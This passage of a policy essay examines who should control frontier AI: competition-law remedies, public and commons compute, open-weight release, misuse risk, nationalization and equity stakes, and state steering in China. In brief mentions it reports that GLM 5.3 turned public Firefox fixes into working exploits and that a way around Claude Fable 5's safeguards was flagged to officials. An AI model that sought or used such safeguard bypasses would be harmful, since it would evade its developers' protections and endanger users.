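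The same arithmetic limits how many companies can survive. If 300 million users each pay $20 a year more than it costs to serve them, the market yields $6 billion a year to cover development, enough for three companies that spend $2 billion each. If each company's development costs rise to $6 billion, the market can support only one, and the number of paying users would have to triple to support three again. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or revenues would grow faster.

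Economies of scope add to the advantage. A general-purpose model can edit contracts, check code and plan holidays, so its developer can spread development costs over many industries, while a company that sells only to lawyers has to recover its costs from them alone.

The advantage from usage data is less certain. Korinek and Vipra say that such data is not the main source of improvement, and they cite work by Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can even narrow the gap if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before. That may be changing, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training models directly on their users' feedback.

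Talented researchers tend to go where the most compute is, because they want to work on the best models and with one another. A new company has to pay a premium to hire them away. Universities lose them too. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022, which leaves fewer people to teach the next generation.

A developer with a better model can also use it to build the next one. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the agents' work for OpenAI's researchers at the prices customers would pay. Few universities could afford to match that monthly doubling for long.

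Investment ties between cloud providers and developers reinforce this, since a developer backed by a cloud company gets both money and chips. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and they warned that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle OpenAI" once it had competing models of its own. OpenAI has since found other suppliers, including Oracle, but a smaller developer might not have had that option. OpenAI has used its own bargaining power in a similar way, insisting in October 2024 that new investors agree not to fund its rivals.

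None of this had produced a monopoly by the time Korinek and Vipra published. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market dominated by OpenAI's GPT-4. A little over a year later, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. But many digital platforms also went through years of fierce, loss-making competition before one or a few took over the market. AI has weaker network effects than those platforms, because a person gains little when a friend joins ChatGPT, so the comparison is a reason to worry about monopoly but a weaker basis for predicting one.

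### What competition law could do

Merger control is the least disruptive remedy. A merger between firms with market shares of a and b percent raises the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration by 2ab points. US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800. OpenAI uses about 28.5 percent of the five leading laboratories' combined compute, and Anthropic uses 19.5 percent. Measured by compute, a merger between them would add around 1,110 points, and the agencies would almost certainly challenge it.

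Most of the deals that matter are harder to catch. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Inflection remained legally separate, so there was no ordinary merger to review. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to examine investments and exclusive contracts as well as formal mergers. They also want authorities to have stronger powers to stop a deal in advance, because a court that undoes one later can't make the buyer forget the trade secrets it has learned. Even a strict authority could only stop concentration from growing through deals, and could do nothing about a company that grew by building more data centres.

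Separating cloud businesses from model development would go further. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced, because a railroad that owned coal mines could deny wagons to rival mines. Under a similar rule for AI, Google would have to sell either its cloud business or Google DeepMind. Whoever owned the data centres would then have no model of its own to favour, so it would gain nothing by refusing chips to Anthropic. A stricter rule would also make cloud companies sell their stakes in developers.

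Separating AI developers from cloud companies could raise the price of computing. Suppose computing that costs $100 to provide passes through two companies, each with enough market power to add 30 percent. The customer pays $169, whereas an integrated company that added 30 percent once would charge $130. An independent cloud company might also hesitate to build specialised equipment for one developer, because the developer could demand a lower price once it was built. Nor would separation create new developers. Google DeepMind would still be one of five leading laboratories, but it would need outside money, and cloud companies are among the few investors that could supply it. Without a ban on such investments, the old ties would probably return.

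A duty to serve everyone on equal terms would restrict how owners use their assets without changing who owns them. US utility law already forbids electricity companies from charging similar customers different prices without good reason. A similar duty for AI could stop a cloud provider from reserving its best chips for its own laboratory, and stop a developer from favouring some customers over their competitors. OpenAI, for example, gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley a head start through early access to GPT-4.

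Equal terms would conflict with some safety decisions. When Anthropic held back Mythos and offered it only to a few infrastructure companies, it deliberately discriminated between customers. The law could allow refusals on safety grounds, but somebody would then have to judge whether a refusal was really about safety, and a company with a commercial motive could always give a safety reason.

Making leading AI companies share their usage records would help smaller rivals, but European privacy law restricts how companies share personal data. Korinek and Vipra suggest making cloud and model companies keep certain data in silos so they can't use it to train new models. The EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes such a duty on "gatekeepers", its term for the largest online platforms. But a company must meet the Act's criteria for three years before it counts as a gatekeeper, which is a long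 time in this industry.

Competition law can do little about the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, because foreign companies or states control them. An American court could break up Google, for example, but couldn't create a competitor to ASML. Akimitsu argues that governments have to rely on export controls and industrial policy in these cases, and is somewhat optimistic about minerals. Gallium is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores, so China's near-monopoly comes from its processing plants rather than its geology, and other countries could build plants too. For the same reason, the United States set aside more than $50 billion for chips in 2022, and the EU €43 billion in 2023.

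### Public and shared compute

A government can also own data centres and lend them to people who can't afford to build their own. Universities could then train and test models without a cloud company's permission, and a public body could use its own machines to check a developer's claims. The public systems below all use an Nvidia chip that runs AI workloads about as fast as an H100.

| System | Who runs or uses it | Approximate size in H100-equivalents |
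|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom (opened 2025) | University of Bristol | 5,400 |
| Alps, Switzerland (2024) | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 10,800 |
| JUPITER, Germany (2025) | Jülich research centre, for Germany and the EU | 24,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (2026) | Anthropic | 700,000 |
| All of Anthropic's compute (end of 2025) | Anthropic | 1,190,000 |

The figure for New Carlisle comes from Epoch AI, which also estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest known runs, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, JUPITER would need about 600 days for a run of that size, even if it had no other users, while New Carlisle would need three weeks.

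The budgets are just as far apart. In 2023 a US task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of the task force's six-year budget in less than a month. In 2025 the European Commission announced a larger fund, €20 billion for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, but Anthropic would spend that much in two or three quarters.

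Public compute on this scale can't produce a rival to the leading models, but it is useful for research, testing and smaller models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Outsiders can study how training shaped that model, which they can't do with Claude or GPT.

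Public ownership still leaves the decisions with a government. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) argues for a third arrangement, in which the people who use a resource make the rules for it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin wrote in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each one gains the full value of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules. She found fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed together for centuries. She also found that the lasting ones tended to share features such as clear membership, rules that members could change, monitoring, and penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence.

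Twenty universities could run a computing cluster on the same principles. Each would contribute money or staff and receive chip hours in proportion. Members would vote on the rules, including which experiments were too dangerous to run, and could see how the others used their hours. A university that broke a rule might lose a week of access for a first offence and its membership for a third. The cluster would need rules because a chip hour, like the grass on Hardin's pasture, can be used only once.

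Communities can also govern data together. In a data trust, people pool their records under a trustee legally bound to act in their interests. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. No large company had much commercial reason to build them.

Garrido-Merchán recognises that shared projects suffer from free-riding and a lack of compute. Even if the twenty universities governed their cluster perfectly, it would still be small.

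### Giving the weights away

Open-weight release spreads control faster than any other remedy, because users can change the model and keep it even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or stops serving their country. Korinek and Vipra also argue on economic grounds that the best price for an existing model is zero, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else.

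A free model brings in no money to pay for the next one, and companies give models away only while it suits them. Meta released its Llama models openly partly because it made its money from advertising, and its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept rival social networks from benefiting. Open releases also tend to be incomplete. Mozilla examined 16 notable ones and found that none included the full data recipe, so users could modify the models but not rebuild them.

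*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes spreading influence over many small models. "Judge" models would score thousands of specialised models on qualities such as accuracy and bias, and a "router" would send each question to the most suitable one. A small developer with an excellent medical model could then find users without building a general chatbot. However, whoever ran the most popular router would decide which developers got customers, much as a search engine does for websites. Most of the paper's authors work for Martian, a company that develops such routers.

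### Would concentration fade by itself?

If open models soon caught up with the best closed ones, governments could leave the market alone. The newest evidence is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which takes each leading open model's score and finds the date a public closed model first reached it. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index of general ability. Barry estimates the gap in cyberattack skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute has also estimated it, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

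| What was compared | How far open models trailed | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, average of leading open models | 4 months | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
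| Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months | August 2026 | Semafor |

Open models keep trailing the frontier by roughly two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap grew to 93 days by December 3 because no better open model had come out. Lags at release are therefore easier to compare over time, and they have not steadily shrunk. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon Ergo 175.

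The true gap is probably larger, because laboratories have stronger unreleased models and developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on public test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. Matching an older model, though, keeps getting cheaper. Of about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, only about $500 million went on the final training of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what worked could copy the results for a fraction of the original cost. This helps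 explain why followers stay so close to the leaders, but a company that wants to lead still has to pay for its own failed experiments.

Even a perfect copy of the best model would not give everyone equal power, because people also need chips to run it. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used forecasts of memory-chip shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many agents the new hardware could run. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. On that basis, the hardware could supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees if it ran today's best models, or about 8 billion if it ran a cheaper one. By comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. A company that owned a quarter of this hardware, Google's present share of the world's AI compute, could run the equivalent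 of 35 million to 175 million employees on the best models, which almost nobody else could do even if the models were free.

Cheap models will put some of this labour within reach of small firms, and the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). But *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, and in a shortage chip owners serve themselves and their best customers first.

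The leading developers are also taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled. If both rates continued, OpenAI's share would rise by a third each year, from about 9 percent at the end of 2025 to about 21 percent three years later. This projection relies on one year of growth, and a fall in investment could end the trend. Still, the evidence suggests that the capabilities of older models will spread without government help, but control of the newest models and the hardware will not.

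### More holders, more misuse

The main objection is that spreading a dangerous capability gives more people the chance to misuse it. If each holder has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n holders. That is about 5 percent with 5 holders and 63 percent with 100. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can count the holders. The least cautious developer also decides whether the capability spreads, because even if ninety-nine companies hold a model back, the hundredth can publish an equivalent one.

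Open models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. As Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports, GLM 5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The browser has more than 200 million users. GLM 5.3 was half a year behind the best closed models at such work, so a lag of that length is not much protection once it has passed. Users can also strip the safeguards from an open model. (Firefox comes from Mozilla, one of the best-known champions of open AI.)

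More competitors also make restraint harder. If each laboratory has a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise to pause, the chance that all of them keep it is 73 percent with three laboratories and 35 percent with ten. Korinek and Vipra favour competition, but they accept that rivalry may push developers to cut corners on safety research, and that society may have to give up some competition to protect itself if AI becomes dangerous enough.

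Supporters of dispersal reply that a single point of control can also fail. Akimitsu cites research on the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which hurt distant companies that depended on suppliers in the damaged area. Akimitsu also cites research on other disasters, in which losses were worst where a part was hard to replace. If most hospitals and banks ran on one model, a flaw in it would affect all of them at once. The people in control could also abuse their position. A company that ran tens of millions of agents while its rivals had few could use them to crush competitors or sway an election, and a state that seized the same position could do more harm.

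The benefit of spreading control depends on whether defenders can use the capability as well as attackers can, which is often true in computer security. Mozilla, for example, could use a model like GLM 5.3 to find flaws before attackers do, and could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Defense is harder in biology, because a hundred laboratories with a good model can't quickly undo one laboratory's release of an engineered virus. The case for open weights is therefore much stronger for a model that writes software than for one that could help design a pathogen, and it is hardest to judge for a general model that can do both.

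The objection also applies to some remedies more than others. Merger control adds no new holders. A cooperative can give twenty universities a vote over one model while keeping its weights on one guarded cluster, so they share decisions about the model without gaining the means to misuse it. Separation and equal access to chips carry more risk, because they could help new developers reach the frontier and join the race. Open release carries the most risk, though a developer could reduce it by waiting until defenders had used the model to repair what they could. The wait would have to be short enough that people still wanted the model when it came out, and it would only work if no other developer published a similar one first.

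## The case for state command or ownership

If a capability is too dangerous to spread widely, somebody still has to hold it, and some people think that should be the state. Governments do not let a private company decide alone who may have a nuclear weapon, and supporters of state control would treat the most capable AI models similarly. Some want nationalization, which transfers a company, or a controlling share in it, to the state. Others would leave the companies privately owned but have officials make the most important decisions.

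Even some technology executives have considered the idea. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman as saying in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. Alex Karp, head of the military software company Palantir, warned that an industry that takes white-collar jobs and refuses to help the armed forces will end up nationalized.

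### Why the state should hold it

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues for state ownership on democratic grounds in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter Forever Wars in November 2025. AI executives call their industry vital to national security, and Altman has compared its development to that of the atomic bomb. If they are right, Ackerman argues, a few billionaires should not control it, and only the state is powerful enough to take it from them. If the industry is instead a bubble, he expects its owners to ask for a public bailout and argues that the government should take over their companies when they do.

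An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) added that the public can't tell whether people who make such claims are building something that could cause extinction or exaggerating its power to attract investors. This is a good argument for letting public officials into the laboratories, but a law requiring inspections would do that without a change of ownership.

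Ackerman also accuses Anthropic of wanting to let a model kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. That is a misreading of the threshold for catastrophic risk, because if a model killed 30 people, their families could still sue the developer.

Democratic ownership is also hard to achieve through Ackerman's proposal, which relies on emergency powers held by the president and the Defense Department. He hopes a future left-wing government would use these powers to take over the industry, but a president he distrusts could use them too.

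In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a national security case for government control. He predicted that AI far more capable than people would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage. He argued that the work needed the security of a weapons programme because Chinese spies could steal the weights from a startup. He also argued that no chief executive should command something so powerful, and that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to work on safety. He expected a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably through something like defence contracts rather than by buying the companies.

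American developers are still private and compete with one another, so the prediction has not come true so far. But the worry about theft was reasonable. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. None could therefore be relied on to keep out criminal gangs, let alone a foreign state.

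Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. The partners would pool money, chips and staff, and together train frontier models at heavily guarded sites in the United States. Belfield ranks this plan against two alternatives, where 1 is best.

| Property | Private companies | US government alone | US-led alliance with companies |
|---|---|---|---|
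| Widely accepted as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for those in charge to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If every row counts equally, the alliance scores 10 and the other two tie at 16. The scores are one researcher's judgments, and a different weighting would break the tie, but they give little support for a government taking over the industry by itself.

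The partnership would begin with a pilot project to buy the next generation of chips in advance and train one frontier model. If that worked, the partners would build larger clusters and absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership. Finally, the partnership could negotiate with rival states and let them monitor some of its work. Belfield compares the plan to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States keeps the lead role. That programme is also notorious for delays and overruns.

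One of Belfield's reasons has weakened since 2024. Belfield expected a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars to strain even the largest companies, and thought governments might therefore have to help pay. Companies are now spending nearly $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres without that help.

The position of allies is another problem. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. A right to be consulted would not necessarily have protected users in allied countries from the June order against Anthropic. Allies would have more influence if they were prepared to withhold what they supply, such as ASML's machines and TSMC's chips.

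### The steps towards ownership

Soft nationalization means growing state control over a company's decisions while the company stays privately owned. When the term came into use in 2024, its proponents expected the US government to add controls one by one as its worries grew, and to take over companies only as a last resort. The main steps are below, though a government can skip some or reorder them.

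| Step | What the state gains | How far the United States has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Knowledge of what companies are building | President Biden required it in 2023, and Trump revoked the order in 2025. Federal testing is now voluntary, though some states require disclosure |
| Conditions on release | A say in who gets a model and when | Case by case, as in the June order against Anthropic |
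| Priority access | Use of models, staff or compute before other customers | Mostly through contracts |
| Equity stakes | A share of the profits, and sometimes votes | Under discussion |
| Seizure | Full control | Trump has ruled out nationalizing the laboratories |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) concludes that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States and that formal takeover remains an option in a crisis. An executive order that month created a voluntary 30-day period in which developers can give the government access to a model before its release, but AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect this access. In an example of priority access, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with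 Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.

The June order against Anthropic shows how improvised this control can be. According to public reports cited in The Cairo Review, Amazon told officials about a possible way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. So a company with conflicting interests in Anthropic's success apparently helped start the process. Officials had no established procedure for weighing its warning against Anthropic's reply.

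"Soft nationalization" is a loose label. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground Boeing's aircraft, but people don't call that soft nationalization. Boeing knows in advance what requirements its aircraft must meet, whereas Anthropic learned what the government would not accept only after it had released the model. A published standard could therefore give the state more power over releases and still make companies more secure.

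The Cairo Review identifies four events that could push Washington further:

- a model crosses a widely recognised line in hacking, biology or research;
- officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability;
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models;
- China makes a breakthrough that appears to threaten the American lead.

Mythos was an early case of the first, and the federal response stopped well short of ownership. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn already lists "potential nationalization" as a possible response to superintelligence.

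### Where the idea of equity stakes stands

Trump first publicly supported government stakes in AI companies on June 5, 2026, when he told reporters that a partnership with them "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July, The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) described an offer first reported by the Financial Times. OpenAI would donate the 5% stake to a public wealth fund, and other American developers would contribute similar amounts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* compares the plan to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

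The offered shares, worth $42.6 billion, come to roughly $125 for each of about 340 million Americans, and that is their full value, not a yearly payment. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax of 50 percent on large AI companies, payable in stock. His office projects that the resulting fund could reach $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per person.

The size of a stake is also a poor guide to the control it brings. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI but legally controls it, so a government with 5 percent of ordinary shares could not block a release by voting. By contrast, the US government's "golden share" in US Steel lets the president veto certain decisions. Nobody has settled what voting rights a stake in OpenAI would carry, or whether Congress would have to approve the fund.

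Critics doubt the motives on both sides. OpenAI's talks became public days after Washington had delayed the release of its model GPT-5.6. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick describes the stakes as a cut that Trump demands in return for not attacking the companies. The timing alone does not prove his claim, because Altman had raised the idea with the administration early in the year. But a company that needs official approval for its next model has an obvious reason to offer the government a stake. In *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea* (2026), Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, complains that both parties see "immediate dollar signs" and ignore the longer term.

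By October the plan had not advanced much. In an interview reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), Trump said no to nationalizing the frontier laboratories. Asked why the government did not take shares, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He pointed to the government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which he said had made about $60 billion. Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

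### What American law allows

Supporters of a takeover mention the Defense Production Act of 1950 more than any other law. Congress passed it during the Korean War. It lets the president direct scarce goods to national defence and require companies to fill government orders before all others. Presidents have defined national defence broadly. Clinton used the act in 2001 to keep a Californian energy company supplied, and Trump used it in 2020 to obtain ventilators and protective equipment. Biden's 2023 reporting requirement for AI developers also relied on it.

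Under this law, the government could probably order Amazon to run an urgent federal job before Anthropic's work. It could also require Anthropic to serve a federal agency before other customers. Lawyers disagree about whether it could make a company build something it does not sell, such as a version of Claude without safeguards. Belfield points out that the act mainly gives the government's orders priority. It does not transfer the company's shares or let officials appoint its directors.

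The original act went further and let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Ackerman would like Congress to restore it.

In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of America's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of steel for the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no authority to do so. Congress had passed laws that allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. The ruling stops a president from seizing private property just because the matter is urgent, while leaving Congress free to authorise a seizure.

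Even Congress would have to pay to take over an AI company, because the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts usually measure by fair market value. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, insists that the owners should get nothing, but under present law they would sue and very probably win. In his earlier essay, he suggests setting contract prices just short of confiscation and, if the courts object, appointing judges who would allow them. Owners could argue that such low prices amount to taking their property, so the plan depends heavily on the new judges.

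Congress has come close to nationalizing an industry before. In the 1970s it moved the lines of several bankrupt railroads in the Northeast into Conrail, a new company that the government funded and eventually owned. The former owners went to court, and Penn Central, the largest of the railroads, received about $2.1 billion. A failing AI company would also be much cheaper to take over than a healthy one. Ackerman expected the AI bubble to burst and create that opportunity, but a year later Anthropic completed the largest stock-market listing ever.

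### What one developer would cost

The government could not simply buy control of Anthropic on the stock exchange, because the company initially offered less than 5 percent of its shares to the public. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion on November 18, which implies about 18 billion shares. Anthropic initially offered 825 million of them, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

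Just over half of the company would cost about $750 billion at the listing price, and all of it would cost $1.5 trillion. Buyers of whole companies usually pay more than the market price, and an assumed premium of 30 percent would raise the full price to $1.95 trillion. Even without a premium, $1.5 trillion is about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year, or $4,400 for every American.

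The government would almost certainly borrow the money. At 4 percent interest, borrowing $1.5 trillion would cost $60 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual revenue of about $44 billion. Taxpayers would be betting on rapid growth, as Anthropic's current investors are, and if the government then slowed the company down for safety, it would reduce the value of its own purchase.

A state that bought Anthropic would get its model weights, research and contracts, but not the data centres it rents. OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would still be training their own models, so the state would own one of several competitors and would have to regulate or buy the others.

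### China's steering of private firms

China already has extensive power over its AI companies and has mostly left them in private hands, an approach the Cairo Review calls "state steering". A company must file a chatbot or similar service with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. Officials can also use data rules, cybersecurity reviews and informal instructions, and most executives have good reason to follow a request before it becomes an order.

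Compute also gives the Chinese state influence over private laboratories. Beijing is pressing its largest state-owned companies to build more data centres, and its latest five-year plan provides for public purchases and leasing of computing power. Many private Chinese laboratories are short of chips because of American export controls, so they have a strong interest in staying on good terms with whoever allocates the chips.

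On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

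If the draft becomes law, Beijing will be able to refuse permission before a restricted model goes abroad, whereas Washington restricted Claude after its release. Published technology is exempt partly because neither new rules nor state ownership of Moonshot could recall the models the company has already published.

The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider tougher measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, a model caused a serious security or political incident, or a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Even then, Beijing would probably tighten licensing and issue direct instructions before formally taking over a company. The main risk for China is that supervision gradually builds up until its companies stop experimenting. Officials seem aware of this, because their plans also stress pay, mobility and support for private firms.

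### Losing people and time

A nationalized laboratory could lose many of the people who make it valuable. Belfield expects the security needed against foreign spies to damage recruitment and slow research severely. Staff might need American citizenship, which could force out the many foreign citizens whom the leading laboratories employ. Staff might also need permission to attend a conference abroad, and investigators would ask about their finances, drug use and sex lives. They would work in small windowless rooms, without their own phones and perhaps without ordinary office software.

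Pay is a more manageable problem. Most federal employees on the general pay scale earn less than $200,000, about half of what Anthropic advertises for some entry-level jobs. But the government owns the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and hires a contractor to run it, so the staff are not on the federal pay scale. A state-owned AI laboratory could work the same way.

How much the lost speed matters depends on why the state took over. For Aschenbrenner, losing speed would be a serious failure, because the point of the takeover was to stay ahead of China. Someone who wants frontier AI to develop more slowly might welcome the delay, provided rivals slowed down too. The security rules don't require nationalization, since a law could impose them on every developer. Belfield thinks companies would accept the strictest rules only if the government required every company to follow them and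 helped each one comply.

### How other countries would react

Nationalization could end the race between American laboratories, since a single owner could order them all to stop without breaking antitrust law. But the United States and China would still be racing each other, and no higher authority could fine either government for refusing to pause, as a regulator can fine a company.

A government takeover could worsen the AI race between the United States and China. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will override a company's safety commitments when Washington considers AI strategic. American analysts often describe China's private laboratories as effectively nationalized. If either government formally seized a developer, the other would probably treat that as preparation for conflict.

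Belfield argues that an alliance would be less alarming than a purely American project, because it is hard to plan a surprise attack when several governments and companies have to know about it. The partners would also need to tell one another when a training run was starting and how much compute it would use, and they could share some of that information with China. This is plausible for surprise attacks, but an alliance of nearly all the countries that make advanced chips, able to sell the best ones only to its members, could look to Beijing like a blockade. Belfield's plan leaves agreements with rivals until its last phase, when those rivals would already have had years to respond.

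Friendly countries might also turn to non-American AI. UMass' *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty* summarises a column by Ethan Zuckerman, who argues that American control over access is leading some countries to consider building their own AI on Chinese open models. These countries could keep using the models whatever Washington decided. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, so tighter American control could leave more of the world's AI outside anyone's control.

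### A safer owner or only a new one

The economic argument for state ownership is that the state bears more of the harm from an AI disaster than shareholders do. The government has to care for the sick, repair infrastructure and answer to voters. A public owner could also accept years of losses for the sake of caution, which private investors would be unlikely to do.

Part-ownership can have the opposite effect. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government a vested interest when it decides whether to limit an OpenAI model. Suppose a cautious decision cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent. At the March valuation, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4 billion, which is trivial in the federal budget. If the whole industry fell by 10 percent and Sanders's fund had reached $7 trillion, the fund would lose $700 billion, which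 officials would find very hard to ignore.

Governments sometimes act against their own revenue. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* cites tobacco, which governments both tax and restrict, and Britain, which promoted electric cars even though it earns money from fossil fuels. In both cases the harm was well documented and publicly known. The danger of an unreleased model would be much less visible, especially if the government had classified the test results.

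The history of nuclear power suggests that a state owner needs a separate regulator as much as a private owner does. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety. Critics persuaded Congress that it could not do both properly, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the safety work to a new agency. The government's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, contaminated the surrounding soil and groundwater over several decades, even though it faced no competitive pressure to cut corners.

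A nationalized Anthropic would still need independent testing, a duty to report incidents and an outside body that could stop a training run. Congress could impose all three on private companies without spending $1.5 trillion. Ownership would also let the government give up profits and redirect the whole company without first writing a rule. That power matters most if AI starts to change faster than legislators can act, but it would belong to whoever was president at the time.

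## The case for human rights limits on companies and states

On the human rights view, companies and states both owe duties to the people a frontier model affects, so neither a company's commercial plans nor a state's security interests settle how anyone may use it. A person whose phone calls an army records has the same complaint whether a company or a ministry controls the model. The view is compatible with private control, strict regulation or public ownership, since it limits whoever is in charge.

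Governments wrote international human rights law mainly to bind themselves. A state that has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, must not kill people arbitrarily or interfere unlawfully with their privacy. Companies do not ratify treaties, and governments did not back a 2003 UN draft that would have given companies duties much like a state's. In 2005 the UN appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, to work on the problem. His work led to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in June 2011.

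### What the Guiding Principles require

The 31 principles fall under three headings:

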